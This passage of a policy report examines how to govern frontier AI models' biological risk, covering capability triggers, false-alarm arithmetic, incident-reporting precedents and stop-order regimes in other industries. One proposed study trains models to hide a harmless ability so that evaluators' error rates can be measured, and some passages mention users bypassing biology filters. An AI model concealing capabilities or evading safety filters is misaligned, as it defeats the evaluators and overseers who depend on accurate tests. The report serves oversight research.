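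Readers nevertheless interpreted the report very differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed it before its release, called the findings "chilling" (The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the models to develop such weapons, a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, wrote that the disclosure had intensified the debate over slowing AI. Outsiders could not determine which reading was right because Anthropic had withheld the details that would reveal the purpose of the research. A confidential report to a government office could include those details.

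### Choosing what to watch for

If no single test can establish danger, officials could instead watch for the warning signs that Panjabi would pair with actions in advance. He proposes three:

- **Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that once required an expert's judgement.** This calls for independent evaluators to test models before deployment.
- **A worrying AI-generated sequence appears in an order to a DNA company or in an automated laboratory.** This calls for watermarks and tracing tools in biological design systems.
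- **There is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work.** This calls for wider screening by DNA companies and remote-controlled laboratories, and on machines that make DNA.

Panjabi deliberately excludes cases where a model answers a dangerous question, because an answer alone does not show that anyone can act on it. He criticizes the current approach on the grounds that a threshold achieves nothing if nobody has decided what should happen when a model crosses it. Bill Gates warned in September that AI had crossed dangerous thresholds this year, including one for biological attacks, and Panjabi observes that no action followed.

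The proposal is promising but incomplete. Evaluators would find the first sign through testing, and investigators would find the second with tracing tools, so both actions must come before the signs they are paired with. None of the three actions is a stop order. A law based on the proposal would still have to specify who must report each sign, how quickly, and what an official could then do to the model.

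The wording of each sign would also matter. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices used models to solve problems at a computer that had previously required experts. If computer work counts, the first sign has already appeared, but the trial by Hong and colleagues did not clearly show it in a laboratory. That trial also did not show the third sign, at least for the models of mid-2025.

Triggers based on deaths avoid this argument, because officials can count deaths. But they come too late to prevent the first outbreak, and investigators might never learn that a chatbot had helped to cause it. Computing thresholds can apply earlier, because a developer knows how much computing it will use before it finishes training a model, and an auditor can check the figure. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of biological capability. A huge model trained mostly on computer code could be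 worse at virology than a small one trained on genomes.

Capability triggers are closest to what lawmakers care about, but they depend on tests whose errors nobody has properly measured. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026), a RAND report from December, uses similar "if-then" reasoning to match hazardous capabilities of specialised biological tools with policy responses.

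A sensible law would set different triggers for testing, reporting and stopping a model. It could require developers of general-purpose models to run tests based on how much computing they use for training, with a separate rule for design models based on their biological training data. It could also require developers to report worrying test results. An order to stop a model would normally need stronger evidence, such as a laboratory study or signs of misuse.

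### How false alarms affect the decision

The reason for asking for stronger evidence before a stop is that dangerous models may be rare. Suppose that 1 model in 50 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. These figures are invented, because the real ones are unknown. If evaluators tested 1,000 models, they would get these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
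|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Safe** | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged models, or about 27%, would be dangerous. The test is still useful, since a flagged model is far more likely to be dangerous than an average one, but an official who halted every flagged model would wrongly halt the other 49.

Halting all 67 models might still be the right decision. If each pause cost $500 million in delayed benefits, the total would be $33.5 billion, or about $1.9 billion for each dangerous model. The pauses would be worthwhile if stopping a dangerous model prevented more than that in expected harm. If such a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion outbreak, and a pause would halve that chance, each correct pause would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, which is more than the cost. If the chance were 0.1%, each correct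 pause would prevent only $500 million, and the pauses would not be worthwhile.

A report costs far less than a pause. If each one took $200,000 of staff time, 67 reports would cost $13.4 million, or less than $750,000 for each dangerous model. Evidence far too weak to justify a pause can therefore justify asking for a report. But a report prevents nothing by itself, so the low threshold makes sense only if someone reads the reports and can follow up on them.

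Regulators could use the same test with two pass marks, a strict one for reporting and a more lenient one for stop orders. If 20 of 1,000 models were dangerous, the strict mark might catch 98% of them but also flag 20% of the safe ones. About 9% of flagged models would be dangerous, which might be acceptable for reporting. The lenient mark might catch 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag only 0.5% of the safe ones, so about 71% of flagged models would be dangerous. That would be a better basis for a stop order, but it would miss 8 of the 20 dangerous models.

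If evaluators retested the 67 flagged models with another equally accurate test, about 16 dangerous models and 2 or 3 safe ones would fail both, so about 87% of the models still flagged would be dangerous. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. Two written exams would probably misjudge the same models, while an exam followed by a laboratory study would be less likely to. Gupta and colleagues similarly distinguish between preliminary signs from screening and confirmed findings of risk.

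A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days, which is too short for a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. That trial took eight weeks of laboratory work, and they published the results six months later. Unless the developer had already run a comparable trial, the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide on a final order using faster and less reliable evidence.

Orders also should not require near-certainty in every case. If pausing a dangerous model would prevent $100 billion in expected losses, a $500 million pause would be justified even if the model had only a 1% chance of being dangerous. The evidence needed for an order should therefore depend on how bad the possible harm is, how much of it the order would prevent, and how long the order would last. A restriction only on advanced virology would cost less than a full halt, so officials could justify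 it on weaker evidence.

How often a flag is correct also depends on the share of tested models that are dangerous. If evaluators tested only models that already showed strong biological capability, and 1 in 5 of those were dangerous, about 82% of the models flagged by the original test would be dangerous. This is a good reason to start with a cheap screen and save the expensive tests for the models that fail it.

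### The studies that would help most

The most useful study would repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's success rate, it would need 250 to 300 people in each group, making it more than three times the size of the first trial. It should include people with some university training as well as complete beginners, and some participants should have AI agents and laboratory robots.

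The same models should take the standard written tests. If high scores on one test reliably predicted better laboratory results, officials could use that test as an early warning without waiting months for a trial. If none did, a law that relied on these tests would be using the wrong measure.

Someone also needs to measure the tests' error rates. Researchers could prepare models whose ability on a harmless biological task is known, train some of them to hide it, and see how many each evaluator identifies correctly. This would replace the invented 90% and 5% with measured figures, at least for that task.

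Independent laboratories could compare designs for harmless viruses from several biological design models, before and after outsiders retrain the models. That would show whether leaving sensitive data out of training reduces what a model can do for long enough to matter.

The misuse cases need a different kind of study. A small group of virologists and intelligence analysts with security clearances could read the full records and judge what each scientist could have done without Claude. Anthropic would have to show them the names and conversations it withheld from the public, which is possible only if it kept the conversations.

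## Do mandatory reports arrive, and does anyone learn from them?

Reporting laws in other fields usually produce reports of events that the reporter recognises and cannot easily hide. They work less well for near misses unless the people who report have some protection from punishment. The agency that receives the reports may also lack the staff or authority to act on them. The United States has run reporting systems for pathogens, aircraft and medical devices for decades. It passed a similar law for cyberattacks in 2022, but the law's main reporting requirement has still not taken effect.

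### Dangerous pathogens

The closest precedent for biology is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The federal health and agriculture departments run it together. The U.S. Code section *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires registered laboratories to promptly report thefts, losses and certain releases. The program's rules extend the duty to anyone else who has the material, including a hospital that finds a listed pathogen in a patient's sample.

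A release includes any event that exposes a worker, so a needlestick counts even if nobody falls ill. Most releases are therefore near misses, and reporting them is compulsory. The laboratory must report a release immediately on discovery, using the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*. It then has seven calendar days to complete the form, according to the program's *FAQ*. Breaking the rules can bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation.

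The 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program counts 273 releases, nine losses and no thefts. Laboratories gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people after releases, and none of the releases caused illness. The program told the FBI about all nine losses. One laboratory later recovered its material, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. The program did not suspend or revoke any laboratory's registration that year.

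The number of reports has grown a great deal. HHS and USDA told Congress that they had received 83 reports of all kinds from February 2003 to the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. USDA's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022) lists 193 releases and eight losses for 2018 alone. The increase is unlikely to come from more registered laboratories, because their number has generally fallen since 2015. It could reflect better reporting or more accidents, but the totals don't show which.

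Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 release reports in 2024, or about 70%. These are often ordinary clinical laboratories whose staff handle a sample on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it. A reporting duty limited to registered laboratories would have missed most of these reports. The AI laws have a similar gap, because a hospital or software company that built a product on a frontier model might see dangerous behaviour first and would have no duty to report it.

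The program's figures also omit incidents that laboratories failed to report. In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in a laboratory. The university did not tell the program until the following year, after an activist group requested its records, and later paid a $1 million penalty. Other laboratories did not report problems because they did not know about them. In 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the US Army had shipped as inactivated. An Army site in Utah had been sending out such samples for about ten years. AI developers could make the same mistake with a model whose biological capability they had never tested properly.

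### Aviation

Aviation handles accidents and near misses separately. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of an accident and of some serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, examine the wreckage and publish its view of the cause, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It instead sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, and the Secretary of Transportation must reply to each within 90 days. Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct an investigation.

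Reports of near misses go elsewhere because of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System soon afterwards and had NASA run it, because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report voluntarily, and NASA removes their names. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

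NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than two million reports by 2023, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a study of reporting in nine American industries. That is an average of more than 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim conclude that the system has revealed hazards that other sources missed. They attribute its success partly to the fact that NASA has no power over airlines and partly to the fact that the industry helped design it.

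But this success has been hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration hired NASA to run a similar system for trains, and only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, since they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The aviation programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

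### Medical devices

Medical devices are an example of compulsory reporting at enormous volume. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. For example, it would have to report an insulin pump that failed while a nurse was watching, even if the patient was unharmed. The deadline shortens to five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

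The FDA now receives more than two million device reports a year. According to one analysis cited by Wei and Heim, 90% of reports come from manufacturers under mandatory reporting rules.

In 1986, before hospitals had a legal duty to report, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of medical device problems to the FDA. They were even less likely to report the more serious problems. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers still often miss their deadlines. A 2025 *BMJ* study by Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022 and found that about 71% arrived within 30 days, while about 9% took more than six months.

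In 2009, the health department's inspector general found that FDA staff did not always read medical device reports promptly or record what they had done about them, and rarely acted when a report came in late. Until 2019, the FDA also let some manufacturers file summaries of certain problems in a database that the public could not see, so doctors choosing between devices had incomplete figures. The records it opened that year covered about 5.7 million incidents.

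### Cybersecurity

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require organisations such as power companies and hospitals to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. According to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), the rules are expected to cover tens of thousands of organisations.

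The duty begins only once CISA has issued a final rule. The agency published a draft in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. In July 2026 it expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule instead went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Many comments on the draft were requests for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other reporting rules.

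An AI law could face the same delay if it left a regulator to define an incident. California avoided this by putting its definition and deadline in the statute, although this makes a poor definition harder to change.

The 2022 act protects companies that report. A regulator may not penalise a company using information obtained solely through a report to CISA, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. But the protection covers only the report, so a regulator that learns of the same attack elsewhere can still act. If CISA believes that a company has failed to report, it can request the information and then issue a subpoena. Businesses value such protections, and in November 2026 infrastructure associations urged Congress to pass a ten-year renewal of a separate 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing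 law*).

The government has also tried to copy the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, brought officials and private experts together to investigate major attacks. In 2024 it published a detailed account of how Chinese hackers broke into senior officials' Microsoft email accounts. It concluded that the attack was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture. The board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

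It also depended on the department. President Biden had created the board by executive order, and in January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. The NTSB is harder to dissolve because Congress established it by statute.

### How the systems differ

| | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | Protection for the reporter | What the public sees |
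|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pathogens** | Anyone who holds a listed agent | Immediately; full form in 7 days | Health or agriculture department, which can also impose penalties | None against penalties | Annual totals |
| **Air accidents** | Aircraft operators | Immediately | NTSB, which cannot penalise | Conclusions stay out of damages suits | Full investigation report |
| **Air near misses** | Aviation workers, voluntarily | 10 days to qualify for protection | NASA, which cannot penalise | FAA waives most penalties for accidental violations | Reports without names |
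| **Medical devices** | Manufacturers and hospitals | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA, which can also restrict the device | A report is not an admission of fault | Most individual reports |
| **Cyberattacks** | Critical infrastructure organisations, once the rule takes effect | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | Regulators cannot penalise on the report alone | Reports are exempt from public records law |

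Wei and Heim attribute many of these differences to what each system is for. A system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both well, because learning requires candour and the threat of a fine discourages it. They suggest that a government that wants both should run separate systems. Regulators usually receive compulsory reports, while bodies without enforcement power tend to coordinate voluntary ones. A regulator may prefer not to hear about problems if the reports would make its own supervision look poor.

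The case for collecting near misses is that they are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim also report broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Most near-miss systems are voluntary, but the rules for pathogens and medical devices show that mandatory reporting can work where the law clearly defines the event. A model nearly giving dangerous help is harder to recognise than a needlestick, so an AI law would need to list specific events, such as a biology filter that stopped working or a banned account that regained access.

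Vague definitions also help companies avoid reporting. When American rules were unclear about which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that a known defect concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the same defect. State data-breach laws explicitly exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key that unlocked the data. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

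Immunity encourages reporting, but by how much is uncertain. In one survey, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, though they may not act as they said. Fear of a lawsuit can also lead a company to keep fewer records, and protecting the report does not solve that problem unless the law also requires the company to keep the underlying evidence.

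Collecting reports from more kinds of people and organizations can fill gaps. The longer version of Wei and Heim's study describes research estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from other sources. Similarly, AI developers, cloud companies, outside testers and users might each see part of a dangerous event. But overlapping reporting duties can become a burden. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

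### Two proposals for AI

Some proposals would treat dangerous AI events mainly as a matter of national security. In 2025, the researcher Alejandro Ortega proposed a compulsory regime for incidents after deployment, modelled on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous life-science research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" arguing that the model did not pose an unacceptable threat. After release, it would report incidents to a government agency, which would help it revise its safety and security procedures.

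This improves on the state laws because officials could compare what happened with the developer's earlier reasoning. If a company had argued that its biology filter would stop novices and a user bypassed it in an afternoon, the agency would know which part of the argument had failed. However, the regime would not cover internal use before deployment.

Another idea is an AI threat fusion centre, where officials from several agencies would combine reports from developers with intelligence, police information and suspicious DNA orders. A single report may not look alarming. For example, a developer might ban an account for persistent questions about one virus in the same week that a DNA company rejected an order for part of its genome, and neither company would know about the other's customer. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a more limited centre, led by the Department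 of Homeland Security, for sharing information about AI security threats.

The name comes from the fusion centres that state and local governments set up after the September 2001 attacks. A bipartisan Senate investigation in 2012 found that much of the intelligence they sent to Washington was late, of poor quality or unrelated to terrorism. To avoid similar problems, a centre for AI would need virologists and people who understand the models. Without them, it could produce many alerts that nobody could assess. It would also need strict limits on whose conversations it could examine, because most people who ask a chatbot about viruses are students, patients and scientists.

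### Reporting a biological finding

Wei and Heim exclude security incidents from their main analysis and warn that sharing information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps misuse, is risky. That limits how far their conclusions apply to biology. Aviation can publish nearly everything it learns because describing a confusing approach to an airport helps pilots and is of little use to anyone else. But describing how a user got a model to help with a pathogen could help the next attacker.

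The Select Agent Program offers a better model for confidentiality. A section of the U.S. Code bars federal agencies from disclosing individual reports of theft, loss or release in response to public records requests, but lets them publish totals. It gives them no authority to withhold information from Congress. After a release from a federal laboratory, the health secretary must notify two congressional committees within 72 hours of receiving the report and update them within 14 days of that notice. If any release threatens public health, the secretary must alert the relevant authorities and, if necessary, the public.

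An AI law could give each recipient only what it needs:

- **The regulator** would get a short notice that names the model, the type of task and the seriousness of the result.
- **A small group of specialists with security clearances** would read the full results on the developer's premises, without making copies.
- **Other developers** would receive a warning specific enough to test their own models. If the problem was a bypassed filter, they might need the technique but not the biological answers it produced.
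- **Congress** would get a confidential account, and the public an annual count.

The FRONTIER Act's option for state attorneys general to receive reports is useful for enforcement, but it could leave a biological finding on dozens of government networks. A sensible amendment would send states only the short notice and keep the technical detail with federal specialists.

Secrecy can also make failures harder to discover. Someone outside the program used a public records law to expose Texas A&M's failure. If the reporting law hides biological findings from nearly everyone, an inspector general or congressional auditor should be able to compare the reports with the developer's files.

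### When the recipient can also stop the model

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, who could also halt its model, and this could discourage reporting. The FAA solved the same problem by having NASA collect aviation safety reports. CAISI is the obvious candidate for NASA's role because it has technical staff and no power to issue orders. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, so developers would have to trust the Secretary not to ask it for their reports. Congress could prohibit the Secretary from obtaining those reports, or choose a body outside the department to collect them.

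Removing names would not help much either. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build frontier models. An official who read that "a leading developer" had found a problem in an unreleased model could probably guess which company it was. Protecting developers would require limits on how officials use the report.

A neutral recipient also could not keep every report to itself. If a test showed that a public chatbot was dangerous, officials would need to know at once which one. NASA's system handles this by excluding accidents and crimes from its protection. An AI version could keep ordinary near misses confidential and require the neutral body to pass on any finding above a set level of danger. The developer would lose its anonymity only for findings that might justify a stop order, but it would still have a reason to hide them.

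Invented figures can illustrate how large a fine would have to be to remove a developer's incentive to hide a bad test result. Suppose halting a model would cost its developer $500 million. If the developer reports the result, it expects a 40% chance of a halt, for an expected cost of $200 million. If it stays silent, it expects a 20% chance that officials will find out anyway, in which case they will certainly halt the model. Silence is therefore cheaper, with an expected cost of $100 million. A fine charged only if officials find out would have to reach $500 million to make the expected costs equal. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day for a single violation, that would take about 500 days.

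Raising the chance of discovery works better. If an outside assessor or a protected whistleblower raised it to 50%, silence would cost $250 million on average even with no fine, and reporting would be cheaper. Companies also care about their reputation and about not causing an outbreak, so they are less tempted to stay silent than these figures imply. Even so, access for assessors and protection for employees would probably do more for honest reporting than larger penalties.

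AI engineers need a different protection from the one pilots get. A pilot fears losing a licence that the FAA controls, so the FAA can encourage reports by waiving a penalty. An AI engineer has no such licence and mainly fears retaliation from the employer. A confidential channel for engineers would therefore need a ban on retaliation, which the FRONTIER Act lacks. Even with a ban, the channel might bring in few reports. The Select Agent Program's confidential hotlines have received at most five reports a year since 2015.

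Someone also has to investigate serious events. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, an investigator like the NTSB could have demanded OpenAI's logs. For a biological event, the investigator would need subpoena power and staff with security clearances. It would also need its own statute, so that an administration could not dismiss it during an inquiry. It could publish the cause in general terms, such as "the developer did not retest the filter after an update", and restrict access to the rest.

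### Evidence that a regime is working

The number of reports is a poor measure of success, because a high count could mean either that developers report honestly or that many incidents occur. A regulator would learn more by comparing the reports with an independent source. Suppose developers reported 30 serious events in a year, while outside testers, whistleblowers and victims independently identified 20. If 12 of those 20 also appeared in the developers' reports, that would suggest developers report about 60% of events. Dividing 30 by 0.6 gives an estimate of 50 events in total, 12 of which neither group found.

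This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes the two lists are independent. They may not be, because a spectacular failure is likely to appear on both. The true total would then be higher than 50 and the developers' reporting rate lower than 60%. With only a few events a year, the estimate would also be very rough. But an official could start compiling the second list immediately, without new technical methods.

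A regime should also be able to show what happened after each report. The Federal Select Agent Program publishes how quickly it follows up on inspections, but not on incident reports. By its own account, in 2025 it issued final inspection reports in 19 business days on average and met its 30-day target 88% of the time. The equivalent for AI would be how long officials took to read a report, warn other developers and confirm that the problem was fixed. An auditor could also check whether a second company suffered the same failure after being warned about it. If that kept happening, nobody would be learning from the reports that arrived.

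Showing that reporting reduces harm is harder. The best evidence in Wei and Heim's study comes from data-breach laws. Aniket Kesari found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies became more careful. Researchers could measure this because states adopted different rules and identity theft is common. With AI and biology, the same few developers serve every state, so no state provides a clean comparison, and catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure a reduction.

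Researchers would have to look for earlier effects instead. They could measure whether developers fixed bypassed biology filters faster and kept banned users out for longer after the duty began. They could also count how often CAISI's own tests found dangerous capabilities that the developer had known about and not reported. Developers would find that count the hardest to explain away, and it should fall close to zero if they report honestly.

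## How other safety regimes order a stop, and what limits them

An official who can halt a product may use that power against a company the government dislikes, or may leave a dangerous product in use because acting would be costly or embarrassing. American regulators have faced both risks for decades with drugs, laboratories, aircraft, nuclear plants and mines, and their best-known failures came from acting too late. That record is only partly reassuring about AI, because an AI regulator would deal with a handful of companies rather than the thousands a drug regulator deals with, and some of them have already quarrelled publicly with the government.

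### Holds on clinical trials

A company must file an application with the FDA before testing a new drug on people. The agency can then impose a clinical hold, which delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, which include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants and too little information from the company to judge the risk. A similar rule for AI would let officials pause a chatbot whose developer had never tested whether it helped novices do dangerous biological work.

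Before ordering a clinical hold, which suspends a drug trial, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone and must send written reasons within 30 days. The director of the division reviewing the drug, rather than a political appointee, usually makes the decision. Once the company has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to reply. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the trial stays suspended even if the FDA misses that deadline, and a company that objects must appeal to other officials in the same agency.

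A hold need not cover all of a drug's trials. Patients already taking the drug normally have to stop, though the FDA can let them continue if that is safer. If the company itself determines that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk, it must tell the FDA and end the trials concerned within five working days of deciding that they should end. A similar duty would suit AI developers.

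### Suspending a laboratory's registration

The Federal Select Agent Program can suspend a laboratory's registration if the laboratory breaks the program's rules or if public health and safety require it. Once suspended, the laboratory must immediately stop using the covered pathogens and secure them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*. It has 30 days to appeal in writing to the health secretary, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review*.

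On 18 July 2019, the program suspended the registration of the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (2019) traces the problem to May 2018, when the plant that sterilised the site's waste with steam failed. The laboratory switched to treating its wastewater with chemicals, which required many changes to its equipment and procedures. Inspectors found biosafety deficiencies, although no pathogen had escaped containment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the program, partly lifted the suspension in November, but Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies. The laboratory regained full registration on 27 March 2020, more than eight months after the suspension, according to the U.S. Army (2020).

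This is good evidence that a regulator can act against a powerful institution before anyone is hurt. The suspension covered only pathogens on the regulated list, so the laboratory could work throughout on the new coronavirus, which was not listed. An AI regulator would have no such list and, at first, no inspectors who knew the facility. Gizmodo reported that the CDC withheld details of its decision for "national security reasons", so the public had to take much of it on trust. An AI stop order based on a biological finding would probably be just as hard for outsiders to check.

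### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, an average of one every three years. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA at first continued to vouch for the aircraft while dozens of other countries grounded it, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

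The FAA relented and grounded the aircraft on 13 March. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), shows that it needed little proof. New evidence from the wreckage and from satellite tracking indicated "some similarities" between the crashes, which raised the possibility of a shared cause. The order took effect at once and had no end date. Aircraft in the air could complete their flights, and airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to a repair base. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

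The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. When it lifted the order in November 2020, it required airlines to repair their existing aircraft and train their pilots before carrying passengers again (FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020)).

The FAA had the legal power to ground the 737 MAX after the first crash but lacked the will, and perhaps the independence, to use it. A House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). An earlier committee report said that Boeing and the FAA both "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash (Good Morning America).

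The decision was also open to political influence. President Trump announced the grounding himself (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*). Boeing's chief executive had telephoned him the day before to argue that the aircraft was safe. The evidence supported the grounding, so this was not misuse. But if a chief executive can appeal directly to the President, the power to order a stop could be used to help a favoured company or harm an unpopular one.

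### Nuclear orders that take effect at once

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally lets a licence holder contest an order before it takes effect. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders*, it can make an order effective immediately if the violation was wilful or if public health, safety or interest requires it.

The company can then ask a hearing officer to set aside the order's immediate effect. If it produces some evidence that the order rests on suspicion or error, the NRC's staff must prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that this means reliable and substantial evidence, but not necessarily enough to show that the danger is more likely than not. Evidence of a 40% chance that a safety valve would fail could therefore meet the standard. A court might read "adequate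 evidence" in the FRONTIER Act the same way.

The hearing officer generally rules within 15 days but cannot suspend the order in the meantime. Even a ruling for the company has no effect until the commissioners have considered it. A mistaken order can therefore do lasting damage. In January 2006, the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately, for allegedly helping to mislead the agency. An NRC tribunal overturned the ban more than three years later, in August 2009, although a jury had by then convicted him of making false statements.

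Davis-Besse is also the best-known case of the NRC failing to order a stop. In August 2001, the agency asked plants to inspect their reactors for cracked nozzles by the end of the year. By late autumn, only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not done so. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) reported that David Lochbaum, a critic of the agency, said its records showed that it had drafted a shutdown order but never issued it. The NRC let the plant run into 2002. That March, workers found that leaking acid had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

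A lack of expertise contributed as much as reluctance. One NRC inspector told GAO that even if he had seen photographs of rust on the vessel, he would not have thought them significant at the time. GAO recommended that the NRC set out in advance how it would decide on a shutdown, including which factors to consider, how to weigh them and how to judge the evidence. The NRC (2004) objected that the draft report lacked balance, but it adopted a written procedure for such decisions the following year.

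### Withdrawing people from a mine

Mine inspectors have the least discretion. If they find an imminent danger, the law requires them to order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except the people needed to fix the problem (U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining*). The written order must describe the danger in detail and specify the area.

MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health Deskbook* defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm", and the statute also requires that the harm be likely to happen before anyone can correct the danger. In a 1991 case about large diesel vehicles with blind spots, described in Ezel's *FMSHRC Commission decision Docket WEST 90-285-R*, an independent review commission required a reasonable potential for death or serious injury within a short time. The FRONTIER Act's definition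 of an imminent catastrophic risk includes no such limit on how soon the harm must be expected.

An operator can ask the same commission to cancel an order, but neither the commission nor a court can suspend it while the case is pending. Unusually, the miners' representatives can also go to the commission if they think an inspector has lifted an order too soon.

The law also covers dangers that are not imminent. An inspector can withdraw miners when an operator fails to correct a violation on time, or repeatedly breaks safety rules in ways that could contribute to a serious hazard (U.S. Code). An AI law could do the same. For example, officials might give a developer two weeks to repair a weak biology filter, and restrict the model's use in biology if the developer missed the deadline.

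### The five designs compared

| | Clinical trials | Select agent laboratories | Boeing 737 MAX | Nuclear licences | Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to judge it | Breach of the rules, or a need to protect public health and safety | Air safety emergency that requires immediate action | Wilful violation, or an urgent need to protect the public | Imminent danger of death or serious harm |
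| **Standard of proof** | FDA finding | Agency determination | FAA cited "reliable and credible" evidence available at the time | Adequate evidence, which may fall short of more likely than not | Inspector's finding |
| **Notice** | Discussion first unless the risk is immediate; written reasons within 30 days | No advance notice in the suspension rule | None | None for immediate orders; the order states reasons | None; the order describes the danger in detail |
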